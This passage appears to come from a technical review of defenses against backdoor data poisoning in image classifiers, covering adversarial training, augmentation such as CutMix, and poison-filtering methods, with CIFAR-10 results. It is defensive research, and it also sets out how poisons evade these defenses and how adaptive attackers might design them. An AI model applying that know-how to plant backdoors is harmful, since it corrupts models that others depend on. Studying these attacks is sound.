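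When the attacker used the spread-out watermark, an L-infinity alteration raised the probability of the target label by 30.61 percentage points more than a random alteration did, while a patch at the center of the image raised it by 0.03 points. When the attacker used a corner patch, the center patch raised it by 3.43 points and the L-infinity alteration by 0.11. The center patch was twice as wide as the attacker's patch and in a different place, so a defender may not need to guess the exact shape or position. These models had already learned their backdoors, so the experiment shows which kinds of alteration exploit a backdoor, but not whether training with them would have prevented it.

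### Watermarks outside the range

Adversarial training can remove some watermarks outside its perturbation range, although the detection theorem of Manoj and Blum requires the perturbation set to contain the watermark. A range of 4 levels was enough to remove a pattern blended in at 10%, which changes each pixel by a tenth of the difference between the pattern and the image, or up to 25 levels. The results for patches, however, seem consistent with adversarial training removing only watermarks within its range.

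Adversarial training strengthens some backdoors and removes others partly because it alters the poisons as well as the clean images. Suppose a clean image of a dog is labeled "dog" and a watermarked copy is labeled "bird". If the cap on pixel changes is at least half the watermark's largest pixel change, the image halfway between the two is within range of both, so training requires the model to label that same image both "dog" and "bird".

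A cap of 4 levels can cover at least half of any change of up to 8 levels. A 10% blend exceeds that limit wherever the pattern and the image differ by more than 80 levels, as they will at many pixels. Covering half the change at every pixel therefore can't be necessary either. Covering a good part of the watermark over much of the image is presumably enough. The search can weaken the pattern on each poisoned image and add a faint copy of it to each clean dog image, and both make the pattern a less reliable clue to the label.

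The other blends that Gao and colleagues tried are consistent with this. In the journal version, adversarial training with a range of 8/255 almost removed backdoors with blends of up to 15% and greatly weakened the one with a 20% blend. Doubling both the blend (from 10% to 20%) and the range (from 4/255 to 8/255) leaves the covered share of the pattern the same.

The halfway argument also implies that an L-infinity range suits a patch poorly. Where the patch turns a black pixel white, the cap would have to be about 128 levels, which is large enough for the search to turn the entire image gray.

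Poisons meant to ruin a model's accuracy on clean images behave similarly. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that adversarial training weakens them even when its range is smaller than the poison's size, and weakens them more as the range grows. These poisons don't plant a backdoor, so the comparison is only indirect.

The theorem still holds, since it covers only watermarks in the set. For watermarks outside the set, a defender has to rely on experiments like these.

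### Composite adversarial training

Since a defender doesn't know which kind of watermark to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of search. In the journal version, composite adversarial training handles each training image like this:

1. Search for the small shift of pixel positions that raises the loss most, within a spatial range of 0.05.
2. Mix this shift with a random one, giving them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and apply the result to the image.
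3. Starting from the shifted image, search for the change in pixel values that raises the loss most, with a cap of 4/255.
4. Mix this change with random noise in the same proportions and add it.
5. Update the model on the resulting image, using the label in the training set.

The random part is meant to recover some clean accuracy. When Gao and colleagues tested it with each type of training separately, a random share of 0.1 improved accuracy by one or two percentage points and hardly affected the defense. At 0.4, the defense usually stopped working.

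The preprint used smaller ranges, 0.025 for the shifts and 2/255 for the pixel values, and described no mixing with random alterations. Its CIFAR-10 results cover seven attacks, with a 1% poison rate for patches and 5% for the rest:

| Attack | Labels of the poisons | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, composite training | Clean accuracy, composite training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
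| Three-by-three checkerboard | Wrong | 100.00% | 2.60% | 81.28% |
| Two-by-two checkerboard | Wrong | 100.00% | 1.83% | 81.51% |
| Random patch | Wrong | 98.54% | 1.40% | 82.01% |
| Corner patches on altered images (Turner and colleagues) | Correct | 88.64% | 0.18% | 82.20% |
| Hello Kitty blend | Wrong | 98.47% | 3.74% | 82.11% |
| Random-pattern blend | Wrong | 100.00% | 5.48% | 80.71% |
| Warping | Wrong | 95.04% | 1.82% | 81.37% |
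| Average | | 97.24% | 2.44% | 81.60% |

The three mislabeled patches matter most here, because the earlier experiments showing that spatial training removes patches mainly used correct labels. Composite training stopped all three at a 1% poison rate.

Average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%, a large loss if the data are clean. On CIFAR-100, composite training cut average attack success from 97.85% to 5.46%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 75.89% to 56.18%, and one blend attack still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

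Neural attention distillation, another defense in the comparison, kept more accuracy on CIFAR-10 (88.20%) and left average attack success at 7.77%, but it needs a set of images known to be clean. Anti-backdoor learning does not need such a set. It relies on models learning poisoned images quickly, and its results ranged from complete success to complete failure depending on the attack.

The larger ranges in the journal version reduced the success rate of nearly all attacks to below 10%, with the wave pattern as the main exception. In its tests of patches at higher poison rates of 5% and 10%, composite training greatly reduced attack success but did not remove the backdoor.

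This weakness suggests that the shifts only partly cover a patch. If adversarial training fully covers a watermark, a model that fits the poisons must get most clean images wrong, so it should not learn the backdoor even at a 10% poison rate. If the search only reaches a distorted version of the patch, the model can learn to tell it from the real one, and doing so reduces the training loss more when there are more poisons. Gao and colleagues reply that an attacker will rarely control so much of the data. That is plausible for images scraped from the web, but less so for a dataset from a single supplier.

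### Attacks designed with the defense in mind

The attacks in these comparisons were not designed to survive adversarial training, so they may make it look stronger than it is. The preprint includes one adaptive attack. The attacker keeps the labels correct and looks for small changes $\delta_i$ to 1% of the training images, chosen so that a model trained adversarially on them will give the target label $y_t$ to test images with a watermark $t$:

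$$\min_{\delta}\sum_i \ell\left(f_\theta(x_i+t),y_t\right),$$

where $\theta$ is whatever adversarial training on the changed images produces. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every adjustment of $\delta$. Instead, the attacker adjusts the poisons so that they push the model's weights in the same direction as the goal would, and retrains only a few times along the way.

The attack failed against L-infinity training with a range of 8/255. Its success rate stayed between 2.49% and 2.79%, whether the attacker could change pixels by up to 4, 8 or 16 levels. But the attack wasn't strong against ordinary training either, where it succeeded only 1.66%, 25.10% and 48.68% of the time with the same three limits. Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of the optimization problem, which leaves open whether a better method would succeed. They didn't test the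 attack against any other kind of adversarial training, including the composite method they recommend.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes poisons that make adversarial training ineffective, even when the attacker designs them using a different training method from the victim's. These poisons degrade the model in general and plant no backdoor, but they show that adversarial training does not inherently protect against poisons designed for it.

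Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that a clean-label backdoor with a faint watermark over the whole image succeeded 98.04% of the time before adversarial training and still succeeded 89.69% of the time after it. L-infinity training is supposed to remove this kind of watermark. However, the attacker controlled the training process, and one who can only add data may not do as well.

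### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can also fail in a way that resembles a backdoor, even without an attacker. Searching repeatedly for the worst alteration is slow, so fast adversarial training takes a single large step instead. This usually works, but sometimes robustness collapses partway through training. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the model still resists the single-step attack it trains on, but an attack with several steps succeeds almost every time.

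*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model has in effect learned a weak backdoor. The single-step search uses the correct label to compute each alteration, so the alteration can carry information about that label. If the alterations to all dog images share a pattern, the model can learn to recognize the pattern instead of the dog. The pattern then works like a watermark, except that it leads to the correct label.

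To test this, they estimated the pattern shared by each class's alterations and penalized the model for producing it. On CIFAR-10 with a range of 16/255, fast training without the penalty ended with 76.62% accuracy under the single-step attack and 0% under a ten-step attack. With the penalty, the collapse did not happen, and accuracy under the ten-step attack was 33.99%.

Zhao and colleagues also applied five existing methods that repair backdoored models by briefly retraining them on clean images. Four restored robustness in all three runs with the basic fast method, but the collapse tended to return as fast training continued. Penalizing weights unusually far from their layer's average was a more lasting fix. The researchers think these weights form a separate path for the pattern.

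The fix carried over only partly to data poisoning. Zhao and colleagues tested it on training sets in which every image carries a faint pattern specific to its class, meant to stop models from learning anything useful. With a pattern strength of 4/255, the fix restored clean accuracy to 86.71%, about the same as adversarial training. At 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.57%, compared with 86.32% for adversarial training. They take this as a sign that catastrophic overfitting is a weaker version of the same problem.

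*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) explains the collapse without any backdoor. Pan saved the model's weights every 100 training batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, but robustness fell by about three quarters. Because the loss barely changes in that direction, training doesn't pull the weights back.

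To prevent the collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops sharply. No run collapsed with this reset and a modified loss, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the reset did.

The two explanations are compatible. Zhao and colleagues describe what a collapsed model responds to, and Pan describes why training doesn't undo the change. Both remedies restrain the weights, so their success doesn't favor either explanation. The evidence for shared class patterns is fairly direct, but calling them a backdoor is more of an analogy, because nobody chose the patterns or a wrong label for them to produce.

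Under either explanation, a defender who wants to use fast training against real backdoors faces the same practical danger. After the collapse, the single-step alterations no longer challenge the model, so it is in effect training on clean images plus any poisons in the dataset. Any protection against a watermark would probably lapse then, and the defender could not tell from the single-step accuracy that the training loop reports. Regular testing with a multi-step attack would reveal the collapse.

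## Training on simulated poisons

Ordinary adversarial training alters an image so that the model errs on that same image, whereas data poisoning alters some training images so that the model later errs on different ones. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022) adapts adversarial training to defend against poisoning. At every step, the defender creates poisons aimed at the current model, then trains the model to classify all the images correctly despite them.

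### One round of training

Each round of the method goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images (128 in the experiments).
2. Split the batch at random. With probability $s$, usually 0.75, an image becomes a would-be poison. Otherwise it becomes a target, an image that the simulated attack tries to make the model misclassify.
3. Give the targets a malicious label, the most common label among the would-be poisons.
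4. Run a short poisoning attack. It alters the would-be poisons, within a set limit, so that training on them would push the model toward the malicious label for the targets.
5. Discard the malicious label, put the two groups back together with their labels from the training set, and update the model.

In step 3, Geiping and colleagues use the most common label for all the targets. If each target had its own random label, the targets would pull the model in different directions and their effects would largely cancel out. Using the most common label also imitates the real attack, whose poisons come from the class the attacker is aiming for.

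For step 4, they mostly use gradient matching, the same shortcut as in the adaptive attack that Gao and colleagues tried. Let $x_p$ be a would-be poison with label $y_p$, and $x_t$ a target with malicious label $y_{\text{mal}}$. The attack looks for the alteration $\Delta_p$ that maximizes

$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_p+\Delta_p, y_p),\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_{\text{mal}})\right).$$

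If the two gradients point the same way, an update that fits the poison also moves the model toward misclassifying the target. The original attack takes 250 steps, but the defender uses only five to save time.

The 2021 workshop version gives the clearest form of the overall objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x_p+\Delta_p, y_p)+L(\theta, x_t+\Delta_t, y_t)\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the target's label in the training set, and $\Delta_p$ and $\Delta_t$ are the alterations within the limit that minimize the attacker's own objective. In gradient matching, $\Delta_t$ is zero because the attacker leaves the target alone. In a simple backdoor attack, $\Delta_p$ and $\Delta_t$ are the same patch, drawn at random. If the attacker's objective is just to make both losses as high as possible, the formula becomes ordinary adversarial training.

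The simulated attack assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture, the training settings and the defense, but not the random starting weights or the order of the batches. The defender doesn't know the real watermark or the target label, and doesn't need any images known to be clean, but has to choose the limit on the alterations, as in ordinary adversarial training. The defender has one advantage over a real attacker, which is being able to attack the actual model as it trains instead of designing poisons on a stand-in model.

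### Mixup, cutout and CutMix as simulated attacks

Many developers already alter training images at random to help a model generalize, a practice called data augmentation. Geiping and colleagues point out that three common kinds of augmentation are simple versions of their method.

The first, mixup, averages two images and their labels:

$$\hat x=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \hat y=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2.$$

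This is what the defender gets by simulating an attacker who blends the target image into the poison as a faint watermark. Suppose the would-be poison is a bird, the target is a dog, and the dog appears at 30% opacity. A pixel with value 200 in the bird picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes

$$0.7\times 200+0.3\times 100=170.$$

The label becomes 70% "bird" and 30% "dog". If the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, its loss is

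$$-0.7\ln 0.9-0.3\ln 0.1\approx 0.76.$$

Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would give the lowest possible loss, 0.61. Mixup therefore trains the model to assign the dog a probability that matches its share of the mixed image, even when the dog is hard to see.

The second, cutout, blanks out a random rectangle and keeps the label, which corresponds to simulating a patch attack with a plain gray patch. The third, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area, so the simulated patch is a piece of another training image.

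The match is not quite exact for mixup, because step 5 leaves each image's label unchanged, while mixup blends the labels of the two images. For CutMix, Geiping and colleagues adjusted the labels. Their pasted squares measured 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, so the original label no longer described the whole picture.

### How well augmentation works against patches

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, had already tried these augmentations as a defense. Their first results averaged only four runs. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the experiment with 20. They stamped a four-by-four patch on CIFAR-10 images of the target class, without changing any labels, and trained a ResNet-18:

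| Training | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy, whole class patched | Attack success, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy, 10% of class patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98.3% | 85.0% | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| Mixup | 99.8% | 85.3% | 23.9% | 94.4% |
| CutMix | 14.1% | 94.2% | 7.0% | 95.1% |

Unlike adversarial training, CutMix did not reduce clean accuracy. When every image in the class had the patch, CutMix raised accuracy by nine points, because the undefended model had learned to rely on the patch instead of the object.

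Mixup fails in that case because it weakens the patch and the label by the same proportion. For example, mixing 70% of a white patch pixel from a bird image with 30% of a dog image's pixel of value 55 gives 195. The patch is at 70% strength and the label is 70% "bird", so a model can still predict the label from the strength of the patch. When only a tenth of the birds have the patch, the model can learn what a bird looks like from the others, and mixup helps more.

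CutMix can separate the patch from its label. If a pasted rectangle hides the patch, the model has to recognize the rest of the bird. If an eight-by-eight square containing the patch lands on a dog, the whole patch is visible but the label is about 94% "dog". Borgnia and colleagues draw the rectangle's size and center at random. Their formulas imply that it completely covers a four-by-four corner patch about one time in eight.

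They also tested two more elaborate clean-label attacks. Mixup lowered the success of Turner and colleagues' attack from 65% to 25%, and CutMix lowered it to 15%. The other was the hidden-trigger attack, in which the patch appears only at test time. The attacker poisons the training data by slightly altering images of the target class so that the network represents them internally much as it represents patched images from another class. Mixup lowered this attack's success from 60% to 20%, and CutMix lowered it to 10%.

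In the 2021 paper, Borgnia and colleagues connect these results to differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example can change the trained model very much. They prove that averaging images in groups of $k$ before adding random noise makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger. But the guarantee covers one example at a time, so it weakens when an attacker adds hundreds.

### Results with simulated poisons

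Geiping and colleagues tested the hidden-trigger attack on a network in which only the last layer was retrained on the poisoned data. Training on simulated hidden-trigger poisons cut the attack's success rate from 55.59% to 24.78%. Simulating gradient matching instead, which they consider the strongest of the attacks, cut it to 3.32%. Clean accuracy did not fall in either case.

For visible patches, they stamped a four-by-four pattern on 5% of CIFAR-10. All the patched images belonged to the class they were labeled with, so this was a clean-label attack on half of one class. One pattern was random colored noise and the other was a shrunken Firefox logo. The defender tried several ways of simulating patches:

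| Patches simulated in training | Attack success, noise pattern | Attack success, logo | Clean accuracy, noise pattern | Training time, noise pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% | 91.77% | 17 minutes |
| Noise, sides of 3–12 pixels | 29.77% | 66.06% | 92.00% | 20 minutes |
| Noise, sides of 8–28 pixels | 33.87% | 54.45% | 88.91% | 20 minutes |
| Optimized patches | 62.70% | 79.86% | 91.77% | 6 hours 8 minutes |
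| Pieces of other images (CutMix) | 25.80% | 25.62% | 91.41% | 17 minutes |

Image patches worked best against both patterns and took no extra time. This is a much better result than that of Weng and colleagues, who found that ordinary adversarial training strengthened a similar attack. But the attack still worked a quarter of the time, so it remained harmful. The 2021 workshop version reported a larger drop for backdoor patches, from 87.38% to 12.93%.

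Training on noise patches helps against the attacker's noise pattern, even though the defender almost certainly never draws that exact pattern. A four-by-four patch has 48 color values, each either 0 or 255, which allows about 280 trillion patterns. The model must have learned to ignore noisy squares in general. This helps less against a logo, which looks more like part of an ordinary picture.

Optimizing the patches did not work best, even though it takes more computation and comes closest to searching for the worst case. Geiping and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong objective or search settings, or that the search should also have covered the patch's position and shape, which they drew at random.

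*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) raises the concern that a model trained on one kind of simulated poison may remain vulnerable to others. The paper tests only ordinary adversarial training, not the method of Geiping and colleagues, whose own results were mixed. Simulating gradient matching protected well against several other attacks that change every pixel slightly, including the hidden-trigger attack, but simulating noise patches protected poorly against a logo.

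*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) found a similar dependence when using augmentation to erase existing backdoors. Cutout with three-by-three squares lowered the success of a simple patch attack from 100% to 28.17%, while mixup lowered it only to 68.22%. Both did worse against another watermark, Trojan, leaving attack success rates of 50.22% with Cutout and 96.20% with mixup. The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when the altered images resemble the watermark.

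### Why wrong labels make the defense weaker

All the patch results from Borgnia and Geiping so far involve correctly labeled examples. Gao and colleagues found the results of mixup and CutMix "far from satisfactory" against mislabeled examples with patches.

The labels matter because CutMix can teach the model to rely on something other than the patch only if the rest of the image fits the label. When a rectangle hides the patch on a correctly labeled bird, the model can still learn the label from the bird. If the image is a dog labeled "bird", hiding the patch leaves nothing that fits the label, and the patch is again the best predictor of the wrong label whenever it is visible.

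CutMix also creates too few counterexamples. If 500 of 50,000 training images are mislabeled poisons, and CutMix alters every image once per pass through the data, the same calculation as before gives about 390 poisons that keep their corner patch fully visible. Only about 60 other images receive a complete patch from a poison, and their labels are still partly "bird". Adversarial training that covers the watermark can create a counterexample from every clean image. Even a few counterexamples may be enough against a clean-label attack, where the model relies less on the patch.

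The full method of Geiping and colleagues has the same difficulty. Step 5 restores the labels from the training set, including any wrong ones, so if a real mislabeled poison ends up in the batch, the defender trains the model on the attacker's label. Simulated patches on clean images can counteract this, but only if the model treats them as similar to the attacker's patch. Geiping and colleagues did not test whether this works against mislabeled patches.

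One possible remedy is to filter the data first. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) trains one network on the poisoned data, uses it to separate out suspected poisons, and then trains a second network with augmentation. Mixup and CutMix both did well against simple patches and blends, mainly because the filter had already removed most of those poisons, but less well against subtler watermarks, where more poisons got through the filter. The paper's own augmentation, AttentionMix, blends other images into the region the poisoned network responds to most. Since that region usually contains the watermark, AttentionMix should disrupt it more often than CutMix's randomly placed rectangle does.

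### Attackers who know about the defense

An attacker who knows which augmentation the defender uses can train a stand-in model with the same augmentation and design the poisons on it. Borgnia and colleagues tried this in 2020 with gradient matching, an attack that makes the model misclassify one chosen image and uses no watermark. The attacker could alter 1% of CIFAR-10 by up to 16 levels per pixel, keeping the labels correct:

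| Defense | Success of the basic attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

Four-way mixup looks excellent until the attacker adapts. MaxUp held up best. It makes several altered versions of each image, here four cutouts, and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is a crude form of the inner maximization in adversarial training, and it has a similar cost in clean accuracy, though a smaller one. (The adaptive attack appears to do worse than the basic one against CutMix, but with 20 runs the difference amounts to about three.)

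Geiping and colleagues let their attackers adapt in the same way, by training the stand-in model with the full defense. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against an undefended network trained from scratch and in none of 20 trials against a defended one. With so few trials, a true success rate of up to about 14% is still plausible. They also let the attacker simulate the defender's poisoning while designing the real poisons, but the extra randomness made the poisons harder to optimize and weakened the attack.

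We can learn little from these tests about backdoors with visible patches, because an attacker who uses a visible patch doesn't need to optimize anything and can choose one unlike the simulated ones. For example, the attacker can use the logo against a defender who trains on noise.

### Running time and accuracy

Simulating a strong attack in every batch is slow. On the graphics card Geiping and colleagues used, training from scratch with simulated gradient matching took 4 hours 14 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell from 92.01% to 88.32%.

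The difference was smaller when they retrained only the last layer. They tested a targeted attack that always succeeded against the undefended model, and trained on simulated poisons of the same kind:

| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 minutes |
| Adversarial training, cap of 8 levels | 5% | 77.80% | 42 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, $s=0.25$ | 90% | 91.24% | 31 minutes |
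| Simulated poisons, $s=0.5$ | 70% | 89.83% | 35 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, $s=0.75$ | 10% | 88.64% | 40 minutes |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.34% | 7 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% | 9 minutes |

The defense works only if most of each batch consists of simulated poisons. At $s=0.75$, it stopped the attack nearly as often as adversarial training and kept almost 11 points more clean accuracy. The two filters did even better and ran much faster. But this attack clusters its poisons closely around the target image in the network's internal representation, which makes them easy to filter out. The same filters failed against both patch patterns, with attack success staying at 68% or higher.

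### Later ways of planting data for defense

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) later kept the idea that defenders should plant their own data, but simulated wrong labels instead of altered images. Its method, FLORAL, uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a limited number of influential training examples. In each round, FLORAL flips the labels of a few examples chosen at random from the most influential ones, then takes one training step with the flipped labels. This teaches the model not to depend too heavily on any one label.

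FLORAL keeps the false labels during the update, whereas Geiping and colleagues restore the original labels. FLORAL addresses attackers who change labels but not inputs, so its results don't show whether it would stop a mislabeled backdoor attack. In such an attack, the mislabeled examples all carry the same watermark, and a model can fit their labels without relying on any single example.

Confusion training, from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), uses wrong labels to expose that watermark. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the defender trains on the poisoned data together with batches of clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt what the model learns about birds and dogs, but not the link between the watermark and the target label, because none of the added images has the watermark. If the model still predicts an example's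 training label, that example is therefore probably a poison. Unlike Geiping and colleagues' method, confusion training needs some clean images.

Xu and colleagues also describe PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor during training to override the attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, planting a known backdoor and then training the model to drop it along with the unknown one.

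## Using adversarial examples to pick out poisoned data

Adversarial training with a small L-infinity range removes many faint watermarks that cover the whole image, but it tends to leave patches in place or even strengthen them. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, therefore filter out patched examples first, then train adversarially on the rest. Manoj and Blum had shown that filtering and robust learning are nearly the same problem when the watermark is within the perturbation set, but this filter targets watermarks outside it.

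### The three steps

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. If the data contain poisons, this model learns the backdoor.
2. Attack every training example. A five-step search changes each pixel value by up to 2 levels, trying to move the model's prediction away from the training label. Delete the examples whose prediction does not flip.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining examples, this time adversarially and with a range at least as large as in step 2. Zhao and Wressnegger used a cap of 8 levels.

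In practice, step 2 sorts examples by their loss after the attack. The method uses a version of the loss that separates flipped from unflipped examples more clearly, then picks the threshold that maximizes

$$q_1q_2(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of examples on either side of the threshold and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their average losses. The defender needs no clean images and no estimate of the poison rate.

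### Why a patched example resists flipping

A change of 2 levels can erase the faint patterns that an ordinary model relies on, but it weakens a patch by less than 1% where the patch turns a black pixel white. The search can also alter the rest of the image to favor another label, but a well-learned watermark usually outweighs those changes. In the experiments, patched examples resisted changes of up to 8 levels, and extra search steps made no difference.

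This sign of poisoning can remain when others fade. Many defenses rely on models learning poisons faster than clean images, but when Zhao and Wressnegger used a patch at a 1% poison rate, the loss on poisons no longer fell first. After the attack in step 2, the loss was still low on poisons and high on most clean images.

The filter mistakenly removes clean examples when the first model classifies them so securely that a small change does not flip the prediction. With a 10% poison rate and the simple patch from *BadNets*, the filter kept 82.34% of CIFAR-10, and 0.13% of what it kept was poison. It therefore missed about 54 of the 5,000 poisons and removed about 3,900 of the 45,000 clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that the lost images matter little because a model learns more from examples near its decision boundary. A test on traffic signs supports this. The filter deleted half of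 a poison-free dataset, yet clean accuracy was only 1.8 percentage points lower than with adversarial training on all the data.

The filter fails against watermarks that cover the whole image, because the poisoned images flip about as easily as clean ones. Against a blended Hello Kitty picture, it deleted 10% of the data but the poison rate stayed at 10%, which is no better than deleting images at random.

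### What happens to the poisons that remain

The results on CIFAR-10 show what each step contributes. The poison rate was 5% for the clean-label attack and 10% for the rest:

| Attack | Labels of the poisons | Poison rate after filtering | Attack success, filter and ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training alone | Attack success, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | Wrong | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100.00% | 1.26% |
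| Trojan patch | Wrong | 0.06% | 1.56% | 100.00% | 1.44% |
| Corner patches on altered images (Turner and colleagues) | Correct | 0.00% | 0.63% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| Pattern that varies by image | Wrong | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Hello Kitty blend | Wrong | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| Faint watermark that varies by image | Wrong | 10.49% | 100.00% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
| Warping | Wrong | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

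The filter provides nearly all the protection against the first three attacks, and adversarial training provides nearly all of it against the last three. Stopping the pattern that varies by image requires both. About 130 of its poisons got through the filter, enough to plant the backdoor under ordinary training but not under adversarial training. Zhao and Wressnegger found more generally that adversarial training can suppress patches when very few poisons are left.

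The range in step 3 has to be at least as large as in step 2. Every remaining poison flipped within the step 2 range, so the step 3 range then includes changes that stopped the first model from predicting the target label. This doesn't guarantee success, since clean images flipped too, and the new model still learns to classify many of them correctly under attack. But unlike clean images, mislabeled poisons contain little besides the watermark that the model can use to predict their label.

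That argument is weaker for a clean-label attack whose watermark covers the whole image, and none of the seven attacks was of this type. Gao and colleagues needed a cap of 12 levels to remove one such attack, which used a wave pattern, so a cap of 8 may not be enough if the attack's poisoned images pass the filter.

With the full method, attacks succeeded on average 3.00% of the time on CIFAR-10, 1.29% on traffic signs and 1.83% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, every attack's success rate stayed below 8% at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, except for warping at 20%, which succeeded 14.28% of the time and lowered clean accuracy to 72.17%. Warping also adds two distorted, correctly labeled images for every poisoned one, so at that rate it altered 60% of the data.

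The main drawback, as is usual with adversarial training, is lower accuracy on clean data. Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.90%, compared with 88% to 91% for four other defenses that need no clean data. However, each of those four let at least one attack succeed more than 55% of the time. The adversarially trained model also resists ordinary adversarial examples, with 47.15% accuracy under a ten-step attack.

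Zhao and Wressnegger did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows the method would want a patch that adversarial training does not remove but that the first model learns only weakly, so that the poisoned examples flip and stay in the data. Adding cover samples, which are watermarked images with correct labels, might weaken the first model's reliance on the patch.

### Isolating a few poisons and unlearning them

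Anti-Backdoor Learning, the 2021 method of Li and colleagues, finds suspects by how quickly the model learns them. It first widens the gap in loss between poisons and clean images, then uses a small group of suspects to undo the backdoor:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, train with the loss $\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is an example's ordinary loss and $\gamma=0.5$. When an example's loss drops below 0.5, this pushes it back up. Clean examples hover around the threshold, while many poisons drop well below it because the model learns them so fast.
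2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 epochs, lower the loss on all other examples and raise it on the suspects:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{suspects}}[\ell].$$

At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, the method isolates at most 500 of the 5,000 poisoned examples and leaves the rest in the training data. It can still work because all the poisoned examples share a watermark and a label, so unlearning the link between the two on some examples weakens it for the rest. Even when half the dataset was poisoned, the method cut the success rate of a patch watermark from 100% to 4.98% and that of a blended watermark to 27.28%. When 70% was poisoned, the blended watermark still succeeded 62.28% of the time.

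The defender needs no clean data and doesn't have to know the poison rate, although the method assumes the rate is well above 1%. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, with 84.76% clean accuracy. Blends were among the harder cases, which Li and colleagues suspect is because a blended picture looks like the natural background variation in clean images.

The method fails when models don't learn the poisons first. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* by setting aside 5% of the data. In a patch attack, the method isolated 95% of the poisons at a 5% poison rate but only 2% at a 0.3% rate. Without a defense, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time at the lower rate. The method caught no poisons at either rate in a blend attack with cover samples. Cover samples train the model to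 ignore the watermark, so the model learns the poisons more slowly than the clean images.

Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, tested three attacks designed to evade earlier detectors. One of them, which uses several patches, succeeded 37.30% of the time on CIFAR-10 without a defense and 99.34% with Anti-Backdoor Learning. If the images flagged as poisoned are mostly clean, unlearning them damages the model's ordinary knowledge and leaves the backdoor in place.

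The method can lower accuracy even when the data contain no poisons, because it always sets some examples aside. Li and colleagues measured 88.41% clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 with the defense and 89.12% without it. Zhu and colleagues later measured 70.35% with it and 91.19% without it. The large difference between the two studies suggests that the result depends heavily on the settings, and a defender who can't see the attack has no good way to tune them.

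### Training a model to know only the backdoor

Pu and colleagues also sort examples by how well they resist an alteration, but they use the result to train a better detector:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset.
2. Replace a randomly placed patch of each image with an adversarial pattern, and measure how much the model's output changes.
3. Treat the examples whose output changes most as clean. Make the model unlearn them, and train it on the rest.
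4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a growing share of the data treated as clean. The model gets worse at the real task and better at the backdoor.
5. Keep the examples that this model now misclassifies, which should be the clean ones, and train a new model on them.

The defender can also use the new model to relabel the suspected poisons and train on them too. On CIFAR-10, this raised average clean accuracy from 84.29% to 86.65%.

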